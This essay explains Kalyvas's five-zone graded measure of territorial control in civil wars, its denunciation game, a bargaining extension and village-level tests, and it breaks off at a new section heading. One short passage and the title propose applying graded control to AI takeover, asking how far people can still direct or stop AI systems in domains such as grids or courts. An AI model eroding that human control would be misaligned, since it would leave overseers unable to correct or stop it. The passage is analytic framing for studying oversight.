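# Zones of territorial control in civil wars as a graded measure, and whether the measure suits AI takeover

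## What it means to hold territory in a war without front lines

In a civil war, two or more armed sides from the same country fight over who will rule it. Histories often date the end of such a war to the fall of the capital, as with Saigon in April 1975 and Kabul in August 2021, but some villages will have changed hands years earlier. In *A Theory of Irregular War I* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas notes that the Vietcong, the communist rebels of South Vietnam, controlled large parts of Long An province in 1960. Other villages never submit to the new rulers, or submit only while soldiers are in sight. Researchers call this local rule "territorial control", and Kalyvas treats it as a matter of degree.

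### The two sides and how they fight

Much of the later research on territorial control starts from Kalyvas's book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. Its opening chapter, *Concepts* (2006), defines a civil war as armed combat inside a recognised sovereign entity between parties who were subject to a common authority when the fighting began. The definition doesn't depend on causes or goals, and it covers most revolutions, anticolonial uprisings and wars of resistance against foreign occupiers. It excludes riots, crime and small-scale banditry because they leave the state's sovereignty more or less intact.

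The incumbent is the side that holds the state at the start of the war, or an occupying power that acts as the state. The insurgents, or rebels, are the side that takes up arms against it. These terms are deliberately neutral because the parties themselves dispute what to call each other. Incumbents tend to deny that there is a civil war and to speak of crime or terrorism instead. Kalyvas gives the example of the German authorities in the occupied Soviet Union, who in 1942 ordered their staff to write "bandit" instead of "partisan", citing psychological reasons.

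How the two sides fight depends largely on their weapons. Kalyvas and Balcells (2010), in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, call a civil war conventional when the state and the rebels can both field heavy weapons such as artillery and armour. The fighting runs along clear front lines, with set battles, trenches and sieges, as in the American and Spanish civil wars or in Bosnia in the 1990s. An irregular war, also called a guerrilla war or insurgency, occurs when the rebels' weapons lag behind the state's. The rebels would lose an open battle, so they raid and hide in small, lightly armed bands, mostly in the countryside. El Salvador, Peru and Nepal had such wars. A third kind of war, in which the state and the rebels are both poorly armed, is often fought by militias in places where the state has collapsed.

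Kalyvas and Balcells count 54% of the civil wars between 1944 and 2004 as irregular, with a share of 66% during the Cold War and 26% after 1991. A measure of control designed for irregular war therefore suits about half of the civil wars of that period, and a minority of the later ones. The classification is also coarse, because it labels each war by the weapons used in its first year, whereas *The Dynamics of Warfare in Civil War* argues that the form of fighting often varies considerably over time and between places within a single conflict.

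### Who can move, tax and conscript

In a conventional war, the front line shows roughly which side holds which territory, but an irregular war has no front line. A veteran of the campaigns against the American Indians said that "the front is all around, and the rear is nowhere." Kalyvas argues that boundaries between the sides still exist, but that they are blurred and shifting, and look messier on more detailed maps.

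Mapping territorial control requires a test that an observer could apply to a single village. Kalyvas classes a place as under incumbent control if the government rules there effectively and its troops and administrators can move about safely by day and by night. A place is under insurgent control if the rebels can keep government forces from operating there by day and by night, and if the government is absent and cannot carry out basic tasks such as collecting taxes and drafting young men. Everything in between is contested, and Kalyvas later divides this middle zone in three to make a five-step scale.

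The requirement about the night changes how some villages are classified. Kalyvas quotes an account of Long An during the earlier war against the French, when village councils could still go about the countryside by day with an armed escort. At nightfall the councillors went to sleep in the army's outposts, while the Vietminh, the rebels of that war, slept in the villages. An observer who visited only by day might well have classified those villages as the government's.

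Taxes and conscription are useful signs of control because they have to happen regularly. In parts of the occupied Soviet Union, the Germans sent in troops and officials only now and then, to round up food or seize people for forced labour. Such a raid takes what a tax or draft would, but it shows only that the army was there that day. For Kalyvas, rule requires a constant and credible armed presence.

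The test for insurgent control mostly concerns what the government cannot do. On that wording, rebels who merely keep the army out of a valley would hold it as fully as rebels who run its schools and courts. The tests also measure control over places, which people can leave. *Social Control in Civil Wars* (2023) makes this objection and proposes treating access to people separately from access to land. During Mozambique's civil war, when the government had to give up a town, it tried to persuade the inhabitants to move to the nearest town it still held, since an empty town would be of little use to the rebels.

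Kalyvas uses the three zones to define two ways a war can divide sovereignty. Sovereignty is segmented when each side fully rules its own part of the country, as in the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39. The Nationalists drafted all the young men of one northern town once it lay in their zone, whatever their families' politics, even though the town had been deeply divided before the war. Sovereignty is fragmented when both sides partly rule the same ground. In what one history calls the "twilight zones" of the occupied Soviet Union, a German garrison might hold a district in name while partisans raided it and took reprisals by night.

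A single country can show both patterns. In Malaya under British rule, the rebels were safe in deep jungle and the government was safe in the towns, but neither could keep the other out of the villages, roads, rubber plantations and rice fields in between. Two sides that share ground don't always fight over it. Staniland (2012), in *States, Insurgents, and Wartime Political Orders*, points out that states and insurgents often reach bargains and tacit understandings, with results ranging from open collusion to grudging coexistence. A district may therefore be quiet because one side has won it or because both have agreed to share it.

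Much ground stays contested mainly because armies are too small. In one area of 43,000 square miles, the Germans had fewer than 1,700 men for security duties, about one for each village or collective farm, and only 300 of them were hunting partisans. A Pakistani officer estimated that the army needed 375,640 men to deal with the insurgency in Bangladesh in 1971, but it had 41,060. Incumbents with too few soldiers put them in towns and along the main roads, and Kalyvas finds that they usually hold these places, even where the townspeople favour the other side.

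### Fighters among civilians

Extra troops are less useful when they can't tell whom to fight. Irregular fighters and the spies of both sides live among civilians and look like them. Kalyvas calls this the identification problem. An American officer on patrol in an Afghan village said that two out of ten people there wanted to kill him, and that he just had to figure out which two.

The problem affects incumbents most, because the weaker side hides. US and allied forces ran nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968, and the CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of them made contact with the enemy. Rebels face the problem too, since any neighbour may turn them in and any recruit may be an agent. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal by its own members than to German action.

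Both sides lack information that civilians have, such as who came home at dawn and whose cousin has joined the militia. Civilians can choose whether to share it, so an armed side that wants to hold a village has to get them to inform it and not its rival. This is why so much writing on guerrilla war focuses on "popular support". Kalyvas thinks the phrase confuses what people want with what they do.

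### What people do and what they want

Kalyvas quotes Herrington's account of the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, where a rice farmer might sit under a banner at midnight and play the outraged peasant at an anti-government rally while a communist organiser watched. The next morning the same farmer might send the children to the new government school and walk to the village office to vote while the government's hamlet chief watched. The Vietcong would then report that 90% of the villagers backed the revolution, and the village chief would report that more than 95% had voted, almost all of them for anti-communists.

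Herrington's farmer is a typical figure, not a recorded person, but the difficulty is real. Both reports could be accurate about what people did without showing whom the farmer preferred. Attending the rally and voting both show who could punish a refusal. Kalyvas sets attitudes aside because they are hard to observe in any war, people under threat have every reason to fake them, and the same act can come from conviction, fear, family ties or the need for a wage. The theory assumes only that a small minority is firmly committed and that most people's support will shift with their circumstances.

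More recent fieldwork describes the same behaviour from the civilians' point of view. *Navigating Violence*, an International Committee of the Red Cross report with research from Cameroon, Iraq and the Philippines, includes obeying an armed group's rules among the ways people cope, along with hiding family members and keeping children home from school.

Evidence from South Vietnam suggests that people may cooperate with a side they resent. When the government forced villagers into refugee camps, many came to resent it and sympathise with the Vietcong, and some Vietcong organisers entered the camps with them. US officials worried about this, but the camps never became a security problem, and most refugees cooperated with the authorities who ran them. Nicaragua offers something close to an experiment, because the Sandinistas were first the rebels and then the government. As rebels in the 1970s,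 they had the support of many mountain districts. After they took power, their troops were based in the towns, and many of the same districts backed the contras, who were rebelling against them. Kalyvas takes this as a sign that allegiance follows control. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't rule out the possibility that the Sandinistas lost support in the mountains by governing them badly.

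Kalyvas claims that as a civil war goes on, control is more likely to override people's prewar sympathies than to reflect them. Most of his evidence in these chapters is examples from many wars, which he himself calls anecdotal. Vladimir Brovkin, a historian of the Russian Civil War, took the opposite view, arguing that an army of 100,000 could not have taken a territory of 40 million people in three months unless the population had resented its previous rulers. Kalyvas accepts that prewar sympathies help decide who holds what at the beginning, and that control and collaboration feed each other.

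Attitudes also change while people comply. In the northern Spanish town under Nationalist rule, the number of people who failed to perform their Easter duties fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937. Fear explains most of that drop, but the generation that came of age afterwards was united and Nationalist, and its support seems to have been sincere.

### A date or a map

A description of a conquest can give either its completion date, meaning the day it counts as finished, or the degree of control each side has in each place at a given time.

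To compare whole wars, a researcher needs a date for the end of each one. Kalyvas and Balcells count the civil wars that began, ended and were still running in each year from 1944 to 2004. The number under way climbed from the late 1950s, peaked in the early 1990s and then fell, as fewer wars began and more ended. These counts require a year in which each war stopped, and so does Kalyvas and Balcells's preliminary finding that irregular wars last longer than other civil wars and that incumbents win them more often.

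Maps that grade territorial control by degree are useful to people who have to act inside a war, or who want to explain why one village suffers and the next does not. The Red Cross uses a simple grading that separates areas armed groups fully control from areas they contest. In *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025*, Bamber-Zryd (2025) estimates that about 204 million people live under armed groups, 74 million of them in fully controlled areas and 130 million in contested ones. The split shows differences between regions with similar totals. The Near and Middle East has 37 million people living under armed groups and the Americas have 35 million, but 23 million people in the former live under full control and only 2 million in the latter. These figures come from a survey of the organisation's own delegations, and Bamber-Zryd does not present them as an academic study.

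Among the groups in that survey that control or contest territory, 81% have done so for four years or more. It may be a long time before any side has full control, and residents need to know now whom to pay and which roads are safe. A map of who holds each place also needs a date, because control can change quickly. Kiev changed hands fourteen times in two years during the Russian Civil War, or about once every seven weeks.

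Writers on AI takeover, a hypothetical in which AI systems come to hold the power that people and governments now have, face the same choice. They can name one date after which humans are no longer in charge, or they can ask how far people can still direct or stop the AI systems in each place and each function, such as an army, a power grid or a court system.

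## The five zones and the theory of violence built on them

*The Logic of Violence* (Kalyvas 2006) divides territory into five zones according to who controls it. The incumbents have full control of zone 1, the insurgents have full control of zone 5, and the three zones in between are contested. In zone 2 the incumbents are dominant, but the insurgents can still reach some of the people who live there. In zone 4 these positions are reversed. In zone 3 the two sides have equal control, or parity, as when an army holds a village by day and rebels hold it by night.

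Kalyvas built the scale to explain where armed sides kill civilians. The theory doesn't cover deaths in battle. Violence is selective when an armed side picks out individuals for what it believes they have done, and indiscriminate when it picks people by their group or where they live. Selective violence can kill many people. By one estimate that Kalyvas cites, the Vietcong assassinated as many as 50,000 chosen individuals over about fifteen years. German troops in occupied Athens used indiscriminate violence when they arrested and shot the first fifty people to walk past the place where a German soldier had died.

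Kalyvas thinks indiscriminate violence usually backfires in a civil war. Obeying doesn't make people safer if those who obey are about as likely to die as those who don't, and the rival may offer protection. After reprisals killed more than 1,300 Greek villagers in December 1943, German commanders received orders to look for the actual perpetrators first, but they never fully carried out these orders. To kill selectively, an army also needs names, and the people who know them are usually the neighbours.

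### Who defects

A civilian defects from either side by collaborating with its rival. A farmer who feeds the rebels, for example, defects from the incumbents. The model starts from Kalyvas's claim that collaboration follows control, so fewer people defect from a side as its control rises.

Fear is one reason for this, but Kalyvas lists others. A side in control can protect its helpers from the rival, register inhabitants, watch newcomers, and deliver what it promises. In the Mekong Delta, peasants paid landlords less rent as Vietcong control rose, while those near main roads and military posts paid much more. The Vietcong could carry out land reform where they were strong, which was not always where landlords had exploited peasants most.

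Kalyvas models the individual's choice as a comparison of risks. Let i be what a person gains from defecting, u the loss from being caught, and p the chance of being caught. Defecting isn't worthwhile when p × u is greater than (1 − p) × i. Most people value survival above any reward, so u is larger than i. With invented numbers, if a person gains 10 from helping the rebels and loses 100 if caught, defecting stops being worthwhile once the chance of capture passes about 9%.

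That chance is highest where a side has full control and falls to zero where its rival has it. In zone 1, only people willing to be martyrs help the insurgents. In zone 2, the highly committed also help them. In zone 3, many people help both sides, and in zones 4 and 5, helping the insurgents is normal. The incumbents therefore have a problem with defectors everywhere except zone 1, and the insurgents everywhere except zone 5.

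### The denunciation game

Kalyvas argues that armed sides find defectors mostly through denunciation, in which ordinary people inform on someone they know. Paid informers are expensive, hard to recruit in contested countryside and easy for neighbours to spot. Some people denounce out of political conviction and others to get rid of a creditor or a romantic rival, but Kalyvas doesn't distinguish between these motives in his model. Many denunciations are false, and an armed side can't check them all. Kalyvas thinks selective violence can still deter people if they believe that some selection is going on. After the Vietcong executed four people in one village as government agents, the other villagers couldn't tell whether the charge was true, and nobody dared to say anything.

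An informer risks revenge from the victim's family. Most people are unwilling to kill with their own hands, but in a civil war they can go to the rival side and denounce the informer in turn, which Kalyvas calls counter-denunciation. Anonymity gives little protection in a small place. In one Greek village, the Germans brought a hooded informer, but so many people recognised him that he had to take the hood off. Another Greek villager told Kalyvas that he had not reported the leftists who caused his uncle's death because there were still partisans around the village.

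Kalyvas turns this into a game between two villagers. Villager A supports one armed side and villager B supports the other, and each can inform only the side that he or she supports. Three quantities matter:

- x is what a villager gains from the death of a local rival.
- y is the cost of the villager's own death, which is larger than x.
- q is the chance that the rival's family will retaliate by counter-denunciation.

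If A denounces B and A's side acts on it, A gains x but faces an expected loss of q × y. A therefore denounces when x is greater than q × y, that is, when q is less than x / y. B's choice doesn't affect this comparison, because in the game B may denounce A whether or not A denounces B. B makes the same calculation with B's own value of q.

Kalyvas sets x at 33 and y at 100, so the cut-off is a 33% chance of retaliation. If q is 0.2, denouncing is worth 33 − 20 = +13 and the villager denounces. If q is 0.5, denouncing is worth 33 − 50 = −17 and the villager keeps quiet. Both payoffs must also be multiplied by the chance that the armed side acts and succeeds, which changes their size but not their sign.

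The zones matter because they determine q. Suppose A supports the incumbents and both villagers live in zone 1 or zone 2. B's family has little or no access to the insurgents, so A's risk is low and A denounces B. The incumbents are strong there, so B's risk is high and B stays silent. In zones 4 and 5, B denounces A and A stays silent. In zone 3, both families can reach an armed side that can kill for them, so q is above the cut-off for both villagers and neither denounces the other.

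The silence in zone 3 depends on Kalyvas's assumption that x is smaller than q × y at parity. He also gives everyone the same x and the same y. If a villager hated a rival enough for x to be 60, denouncing at q = 0.5 would be worth +10, and two such villagers would denounce each other. Mutual denunciation could also occur if both sides were strong enough to protect their informers in the same village. Kalyvas considers this very unlikely, because each side is fighting to be the only power there.

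*Control and Collaboration* (Mosinger 2019) turns the model into a classroom game. Students play soldiers of two armies or villagers from four clans, and rounds of rock-paper-scissors decide which zone the village is in. The soldiers then have three minutes to question the villagers before making an arrest. At parity, both armies stay in the room, and under the model the villagers should say nothing. Some students talk freely anyway, and the soldiers tend to arrest them quickly. Students risk only points, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what villagers do under threat of death. But the game does show how much the prediction depends on people judging the risk correctly and caring about it.

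### When an armed side kills

In the last step, an armed side compares the benefit of killing, b, with its drawback, v. Killing removes defectors and, more importantly, deters others from defecting. But it may also drive people to the rival, especially if the rival is nearby and the victims seem innocent. The side kills when b is greater than v.

The denunciation game alone implies that there will be informers in zone 1, but Kalyvas expects the incumbents to kill almost no one there. The incumbents know that hardly anyone in zone 1 can be working for the insurgents, so a denunciation probably comes from a private grudge. They also have enough officials to watch people directly. If they ignore the accusations long enough, villagers stop making them. The incumbents may still imprison people or punish ordinary criminals, but they have little reason to kill to prevent defection.

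Incumbents are most likely to use selective violence in zone 2, where there are real defectors to find and the incumbents can protect the people who name them. In zone 3 they have an even stronger motive for violence but don't know who the defectors are, and killing at random could drive much of the village to the insurgents, who are already present. The same reasoning applies to the insurgents with the scale reversed.

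Indiscriminate violence follows a different pattern because it does not require informers. A side is less likely to use it where it has more control. The incumbents are most likely to use it in zone 5, where they know least about individuals, and somewhat less likely in zone 4. The table lists the predictions.

| Zone | Control | Defection | Denunciation | Selective violence | Indiscriminate violence |
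|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full incumbent | Almost none to the insurgents | To the incumbents, but mostly false and ignored | None expected | By insurgents, if any |
| 2 | Dominant incumbent | Committed people help the insurgents | To the incumbents | High, by incumbents | By insurgents, less likely than in zone 1 |
| 3 | Parity | Many people help both sides | None | None expected | Unlikely |
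| 4 | Dominant insurgent | Committed people help the incumbents | To the insurgents | High, by insurgents | By incumbents, less likely than in zone 5 |
| 5 | Full insurgent | Almost none to the incumbents | To the insurgents, but mostly false and ignored | None expected | By incumbents, if any |

### Why quiet at parity surprised readers

Many writers had expected violence to be worst where control was most in dispute. Kalyvas thinks Hannah Arendt's claim that violence appears where power is in jeopardy implies this. The security dilemma, an idea from international relations, implies it too, because two vulnerable neighbours each read the other's defensive moves as preparations for attack and are tempted to strike first. If people take revenge when no authority restrains them, revenge killings should also be most common where control is evenly split. Lancaster, who reviewed the book for *Strategic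 Studies Quarterly*, credited Kalyvas with undermining the assumption that the most contested areas see the most violence.

Kalyvas predicts the opposite because selective violence requires both an armed group and civilians who will inform. Civilians can denounce a neighbour most safely where one side has full control, but that side has little use for the names. Armed groups want names most at parity, where nobody will supply them. Only in zones 2 and 4 do armed groups both want names and get them.

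In conventional war, the front line is the most violent place. The nearest equivalent in an irregular war is the village at parity, which Kalyvas expects to be relatively peaceful for civilians. The prediction doesn't cover fighting between soldiers, who may still ambush one another on the road outside. If the prediction holds, a village at parity can look as quiet in a list of attacks as one under full control.

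### What kind of scale this is

The five zones form an ordinal scale, which ranks places by how much control the insurgents have but doesn't measure the size of the differences. A village in zone 4 is more under insurgent control than a village in zone 2, but not twice as much, and the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. A higher number isn't better or worse, since the government rules securely in zone 1 and the insurgents do in zone 5.

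This affects what one can do with the numbers. Consider three districts with ten villages each:

- In the first district, five villages are in zone 1 and five are in zone 5.
- In the second district, all ten villages are in zone 3.
- In the third district, five villages are in zone 2 and five are in zone 4.

The average is 3 in every district. In the first district, each side fully controls its own villages, so neither has many defectors to kill. In the second, nobody informs. Only the third should see much selective violence, with the incumbents killing in half the villages and the insurgents in the other half. Someone who knew only the average could not tell whether a district was partitioned or had both sides present in every village, or whether it was dangerous or quiet.

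A straight-line analysis has the same problem. If zones 2 and 4 score 1 for selective violence, the other zones score 0, and every zone has the same number of villages, the best-fitting straight line is flat. That would suggest that control has nothing to do with killing. If only killings by the insurgents count, the line slopes upwards and is highest in zone 5, where the theory expects the insurgents to do no selective killing. A researcher therefore has to compare the zones one by one.

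Kalyvas also uses the mix of zones to compare whole wars. He expects the deadliest wars to have a lot of indiscriminate violence, frequent shifts of control that leave much of the country in zones 2 and 4, and few places at parity or under full control. Two wars of equal length could therefore have very different death tolls. One might be a stalemate in which control rarely changes and few civilians die, as happened in parts of El Salvador late in the war. In the other, foreign help might repeatedly rescue whichever side was losing and let it retake ground, as in Kalyvas's example of the American and North Vietnamese interventions in South Vietnam.

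The scale also reduces two quantities to one. The denunciation game has a separate level of control for each armed side, but in Kalyvas's simulation one side's level always falls from 1 to 0 as the other's rises from 0 to 1, so parity means that each side has half. A place where both sides are weak would get the same number as a place where both are strong, even though the second is where the game could produce mutual denunciation.

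### What the model assumes

Civilians in the model believe that control of their village is stable, so they judge the risk of retaliation by who is strong now when deciding whether to denounce a neighbor. A villager who expected the rebels back next month would be much more careful about denouncing a rebel's cousin, even in zone 1. Kalyvas defends the assumption by arguing that people tend to underestimate how long a civil war will last and how often control will shift. A former fighter in Kenya's Mau Mau revolt recalled that most people thought in terms of a few months. When Renamo rebels reached one Mozambican village in 1984, they told the inhabitants that the government would never return.

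The defence is reasonable for the start of a war but weaker for its later years, when villagers may have seen control change several times. It also fits poorly with Kalyvas's argument that control brings collaboration partly because people want to be on the winning side, which requires them to think about the future. He answers that war cuts people off from news, so they judge the future mostly by what they can see locally.

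The model has no zone for a place that nobody rules, because in the model one side moves in whenever the other leaves. Yet the "twilight zones" of the occupied Soviet Union included areas where neither the Germans nor the partisans had enough men to command steady obedience. Such places would have to go into zone 3, along with villages where both sides are active every week.

Kalyvas's theory takes large shifts in control as given. An armed side can tighten its hold on a village by killing defectors, but it conquers new territory with troops, and Kalyvas doesn't try to explain where commanders send them. If a battalion arrives and moves a village from zone 4 to zone 2, the theory predicts only what is likely to happen to civilians afterward.

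Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, accepts that several other assumptions can be relaxed. Armed sides may get information from captured or defecting fighters instead of civilians. A place may have more than two armed sides, or one side may be so much stronger that it can gather intelligence deep inside its rival's territory. Violence may serve purposes other than preventing defection, such as protecting a smuggling business. Much of this list came from studies that tested the zones in particular villages and cities.

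Kalyvas also discusses a theory that doesn't start from control, Jeremy Weinstein's argument that the amount of violence depends on whom a rebel group recruits. Groups with money attract opportunists who abuse civilians, while poor groups have to rely on committed members and behave with more restraint. Kalyvas proposes adding such differences between groups to the model, since they could affect how well a group gathers information. This is plausible, but the two theories disagree about some cases. Under the zone model, a rich and undisciplined group with full control of a district should largely leave civilians alone, but under Weinstein's theory it should go on abusing them.

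The theory also applies only to irregular war. Laia Balcells studied the Spanish Civil War, in which front lines left little contested territory behind them. She found that the first round of killings was worst where the rival political camps had won nearly equal votes before the war, although one side already had military control of those places.

### Adding bargaining between the armed sides

Kalyvas's book had received 6,078 citations by the end of 2023, according to *The Enduring Influence of The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2023). But researchers who wanted to explain battles mostly used a different theory, developed by the political scientist James Fearon. He argues that because fighting harms both sides, two sides that know each other's strength should be able to find a division of territory that both prefer to a battle. War therefore needs a further explanation, such as hidden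 information or a fear that the other side will break the deal.

Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025) combine the two theories in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*. They object to treating control as given, because armed groups often bargain over it, as Staniland pointed out. In African event records for 2019 to 2023, 34% of territorial transfers happened without violence. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, government militiamen ruled by day and the Vietcong collected taxes by night, and each side kept to certain limits because the other could retaliate. In Bosnia, United Nations peacekeepers intercepted a call in which Muslim and Serb commanders discussed what the Serbs would charge to shell the Croats.

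The new model has two stages. An armed group that holds a territory first offers its rival a share of control. If the rival refuses, they fight, and the winner takes full control. The group that held the territory at the start then has to deal with civilians who may defect to the rival. Kikuta and colleagues leave out the two villagers' game and instead assume that a group's chance of identifying a real defector equals its share of control, so a group with 60% of control picks the right person 60% of the time.

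A deal that avoids a battle often leaves control divided, and divided control gives civilians room to defect. An armed group then has to kill suspected defectors to keep its share. Kikuta and colleagues call this burden a "cost of peace". If this cost is high enough, the group prefers to fight for full control, even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is. Fearon's two standard explanations for war don't cover this case.

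In one illustration of this choice, Kikuta and colleagues give full control a value of 1 for the group that holds the territory. A successful defection lowers that group's payoff by 0.4, and a battle lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Civilians gain 2 from a safe defection and lose 1 if they are killed. If each side has an even chance of winning a battle, the rival will accept a deal that leaves the group with about 57% of control.

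If killing an innocent person lowers the group's payoff by 0.25, the deal is worth about 0.29 to the group after the losses from defections and mistaken killings. A battle is worth 0.20, so the group takes the deal and kills civilians. If killing an innocent person lowers the payoff by 0.5, the deal is worth only about 0.19, and the group fights instead. Kikuta and colleagues conclude that sanctions or public shaming over the killing of civilians could lead to more battles. A ceasefire that makes battles less worthwhile for the group could also lead to more killings of civilians, and they cite evidence of this from Colombia.

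The model's results differ when one side is much stronger. A holder with a large military advantage keeps nearly full control by agreement, and the threat of punishment is enough to deter defection. A very weak holder gives up nearly everything and doesn't kill, because it can't tell who the defectors are.

The simplified version reproduces the five zones imperfectly. Kalyvas expects a side to kill selectively where it has more than half of the control. In the new model, this happens only if killing an innocent person harms the group at least as much as a defection does, and if civilians value a safe defection more than they fear death. Kalyvas assumes the opposite about civilians. A different rule for how well a group identifies defectors could remove this mismatch, so the model is best read as an argument about why groups choose between battles and killings rather than a prediction of the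 exact level of control at which they kill.

The model's most serious challenge to Kalyvas is that studies may overstate the effect of control on violence. If groups accept divided control mainly where killing civilians works well, killings will be common under divided control partly for that reason. A researcher who compares zones without measuring how well violence works would then credit control with too much of the difference. Kikuta and colleagues tested how much this could matter using earlier data on Vietcong violence in 12,532 South Vietnamese hamlets in the second half of 1969. They had no measure of how well violence worked, but they calculated that if it were about as closely related to killings as parity is, the evidence that killings peak under dominant Vietcong control would no longer be convincing. Whether the relationship is that close remains unknown.

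Their example of peace becoming too damaging to keep is Sri Lanka. In February 2002 the government and the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate Tamil state, signed a ceasefire that let the Tigers' members enter government areas. The Tigers used this to recruit helpers in the capital. One of them, a gardener, helped gunmen study the habits of the foreign minister, Lakshman Kadirgamar, whom they shot in August 2005 after his regular night swim. The government declared a state of emergency and had detained at least 452 people by March 2006, but attacks kept increasing. The government returned to full-scale war that summer and destroyed the Tigers in May 2009.

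The sequence fits the argument, but in this account the government responded to defection mainly with mass arrests, while the model is about killing. A simpler explanation is that the Tigers had become weaker. A faction had split off in March 2004, and the tsunami that December had hit Tiger strongholds hard. Kikuta and colleagues reply that the government waited nearly two years after the split and the tsunami before attacking, and they quote President Mahinda Rajapaksa as saying that a landmine attack on a bus had compelled him to go to war. A president's justification for a war is weak evidence of the reason for it, and a government may need two years to prepare an offensive.

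## Village and city studies that tested the five zones

To test Kalyvas's predictions, a researcher has to know who controlled each village and whom the armed sides killed there. Good records of either are rare. *Esbozo de una teoría de la violencia* (Kalyvas 2017), an essay written before the book and later put online, gives some of the reasons. Each side plays down its own killings and exaggerates its rival's. People who collect data concentrate on massacres, which made up only a small part of the violence in Algeria, and neglect villages where nothing happened. Hardly anyone records who controlled a place at the time.

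His remedy is to study every village in an administrative region, including those with little or no violence, and reconstruct what happened from interviews and archives. Because the region's borders predate the war, the researcher has less room to pick villages that suit the theory.

### The Argolid, 1943–44

Kalyvas tested the five zones in the Argolid, a region of the Peloponnese in southern Greece. The Greek Civil War lasted from 1943 to 1949 and began while Germany occupied the country. In its first phase, the incumbents were the Germans and the Greek militias that fought for them. The insurgents belonged to the National Liberation Front, which the Communist Party had created in 1941.

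In *Coding Protocols*, an appendix to the book's online edition, Kalyvas (2012) counts 61 villages in two of the region's three counties. He included all but two of the communes there and usually treated an outlying hamlet as a separate village if it had more than 200 people. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, a review with the same title as the book, Balcells (2016) gives the number as 62. Kalyvas assigned each village a zone at four points between September 1943 and October 1944, which makes 248 observations. He thought the region suited the test because its farms were all similar in size, so differences in landholding could not explain why one village suffered more than another.

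The evidence came from interviews, secondary sources and a judicial archive that, according to Lancaster, nobody had tapped before. Kalyvas turned it into zone codes with these rules:

- In zone 1, incumbent soldiers have a permanent garrison in the village or within an hour of it, and they and their officials move about freely by day and night. The rebels have no secret organisation there, because they never set one up or because the incumbents destroyed it completely.
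- In zone 2, the incumbents have the same garrison and the same freedom of movement, but a secret rebel organisation meets in the village and rebel fighters visit now and then at night.
- In zone 3, the incumbents have a garrison in the village, but its soldiers don't move freely at night and officials usually sleep away from home. Rebel organisers are active, and rebel fighters come regularly after dark.
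- Zones 4 and 5 mirror zones 2 and 1, with the garrison and the officials belonging to the rebels.

Most of these rules concern things a villager might remember, such as where the soldiers slept, and none concerns what the villagers wanted.

Kalyvas (2012), in *Empirics II*, the chapter on this test, calls the results broadly supportive of the theory. Balcells reports that Kalyvas's statistical models link zone 2 with more violence by the incumbents and zone 4 with more violence by the insurgents. In the Argolid, each side's violence peaked one step short of full control. A simpler theory, that armed sides kill most where they are strongest, would predict peaks in zones 1 and 5. Kalyvas (2012), in *Empirics I*, quotes a version of that theory from the writer Kevin Andrews, who asked whether the Right or the Left had committed more crimes in one area and was told that whichever side had the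 most power in a district also had the most opportunity.

Kalyvas also traced the people who had denounced victims, and he often found a prewar quarrel over an inheritance, a love affair or business. Some of these quarrels had led to lawsuits, but villages with more prewar lawsuits did not have significantly more violence. This fits the theory that people hold grudges everywhere, and that whether a grudge leads to killing depends on control.

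The theory was wrong in what Lancaster calls a handful of cases. Some villages stayed peaceful even though the theory predicted that denouncing someone there would be safe. Kalyvas thinks people in these villages had once avoided violence under pressure, and their neighbours later repaid them with restraint. Elsewhere there was more killing than the theory predicted. He attributes this to revenge, but adds that people mostly took revenge where retaliation was unlikely.

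Both explanations conflict with an assumption Kalyvas states in the earlier essay, that the past doesn't matter. In the model, villagers behave the same way after the third change of control as after the first. He warned in that essay that recent victims might take risks others wouldn't, such as denouncing a neighbour in zone 3. The evidence from the Argolid suggests that a village's history can also keep it quiet.

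Kalyvas ran a more indirect test, based on altitude, for the later phase of the war, when the Greek government had replaced the Germans as the incumbent. Unlike the Germans, the government tried to hold the mountains, so he expected contested ground and killing to move uphill. The killing did move uphill, but Balcells finds the test unconvincing because Kalyvas inferred who controlled those villages from what each incumbent wanted to control.

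In *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas describes a companion study of Almopia, a region of northern Greece divided between hostile ethnic groups. Violence was much less widespread there than in the Argolid. He explains this mainly by how the two sides fought, including the incumbents' ability to move people out of the mountains and close to defended towns. A researcher who looked only at the zones could therefore mistake an emptied mountain village for one where full rebel control had prevented killings.

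### What witnesses can establish after fifty years

Kalyvas had finished the Argolid study when he began fieldwork in Almopia in 2000, more than half a century after the killings. Deaths and garrisons leave evidence that a researcher can cross-check, but a secret meeting that came to nothing may leave none.

The difference between zone 1 and zone 2 depends on whether the rebels had a secret organisation in the village. One sign of such an organisation is that someone was killed for belonging to it. If a coder relies on that sign, violent villages will tend to be coded as zone 2 and quiet ones as zone 1, so violence will peak in zone 2 whether or not the theory is right.

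Balcells raises a version of this objection, arguing that if a village belongs in zone 1 only when no opponents remain there, the absence of violence is partly built into the category. She also asks whether anyone without exhaustive knowledge of the region could reproduce the codes. The written rules partly address these concerns, since coders can record garrisons and movement at night without counting killings. Kalyvas also found that control in the Argolid depended largely on geography, which killings could not change. But the rules don't specify how a coder should detect a hidden organisation fifty years later.

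It is also hard to establish how killers chose their victims. Balcells points out that people disguise their motives or later rationalise what they did. She gives the example of an army that bombs a whole town for supporting the other side. The bombing counts as indiscriminate because nobody picked out individual victims, yet the army would have spared the town if its people had behaved differently.

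Greek politics may also have affected what witnesses remembered and were willing to say. Sfikas and Mahera (*Does the Iliad need an Agamemnon Version?*, 2012) describe how the Right's account of the war dominated until the military dictatorship fell in 1974. The Left kept a quieter story of heroism and defeat, which later gained ground among scholars. They attack Kalyvas as a leader of a "new wave" of historians who, in their view, have revived the old right-wing claim that the rebels owed their mass support mainly to terror. Kalyvas notes that the winners of a civil war are reluctant to allow research into killings they may be responsible for.

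If the winning side's courts pursued killings by rebels more eagerly than killings by militias, the judicial archive would overstate how violent the rebels were relative to the militias. This bias would do less harm to a comparison of zones for one side at a time, because missing the same share of the militias' killings in every zone wouldn't change which zone had the most.

### Vietcong killings and government bombing

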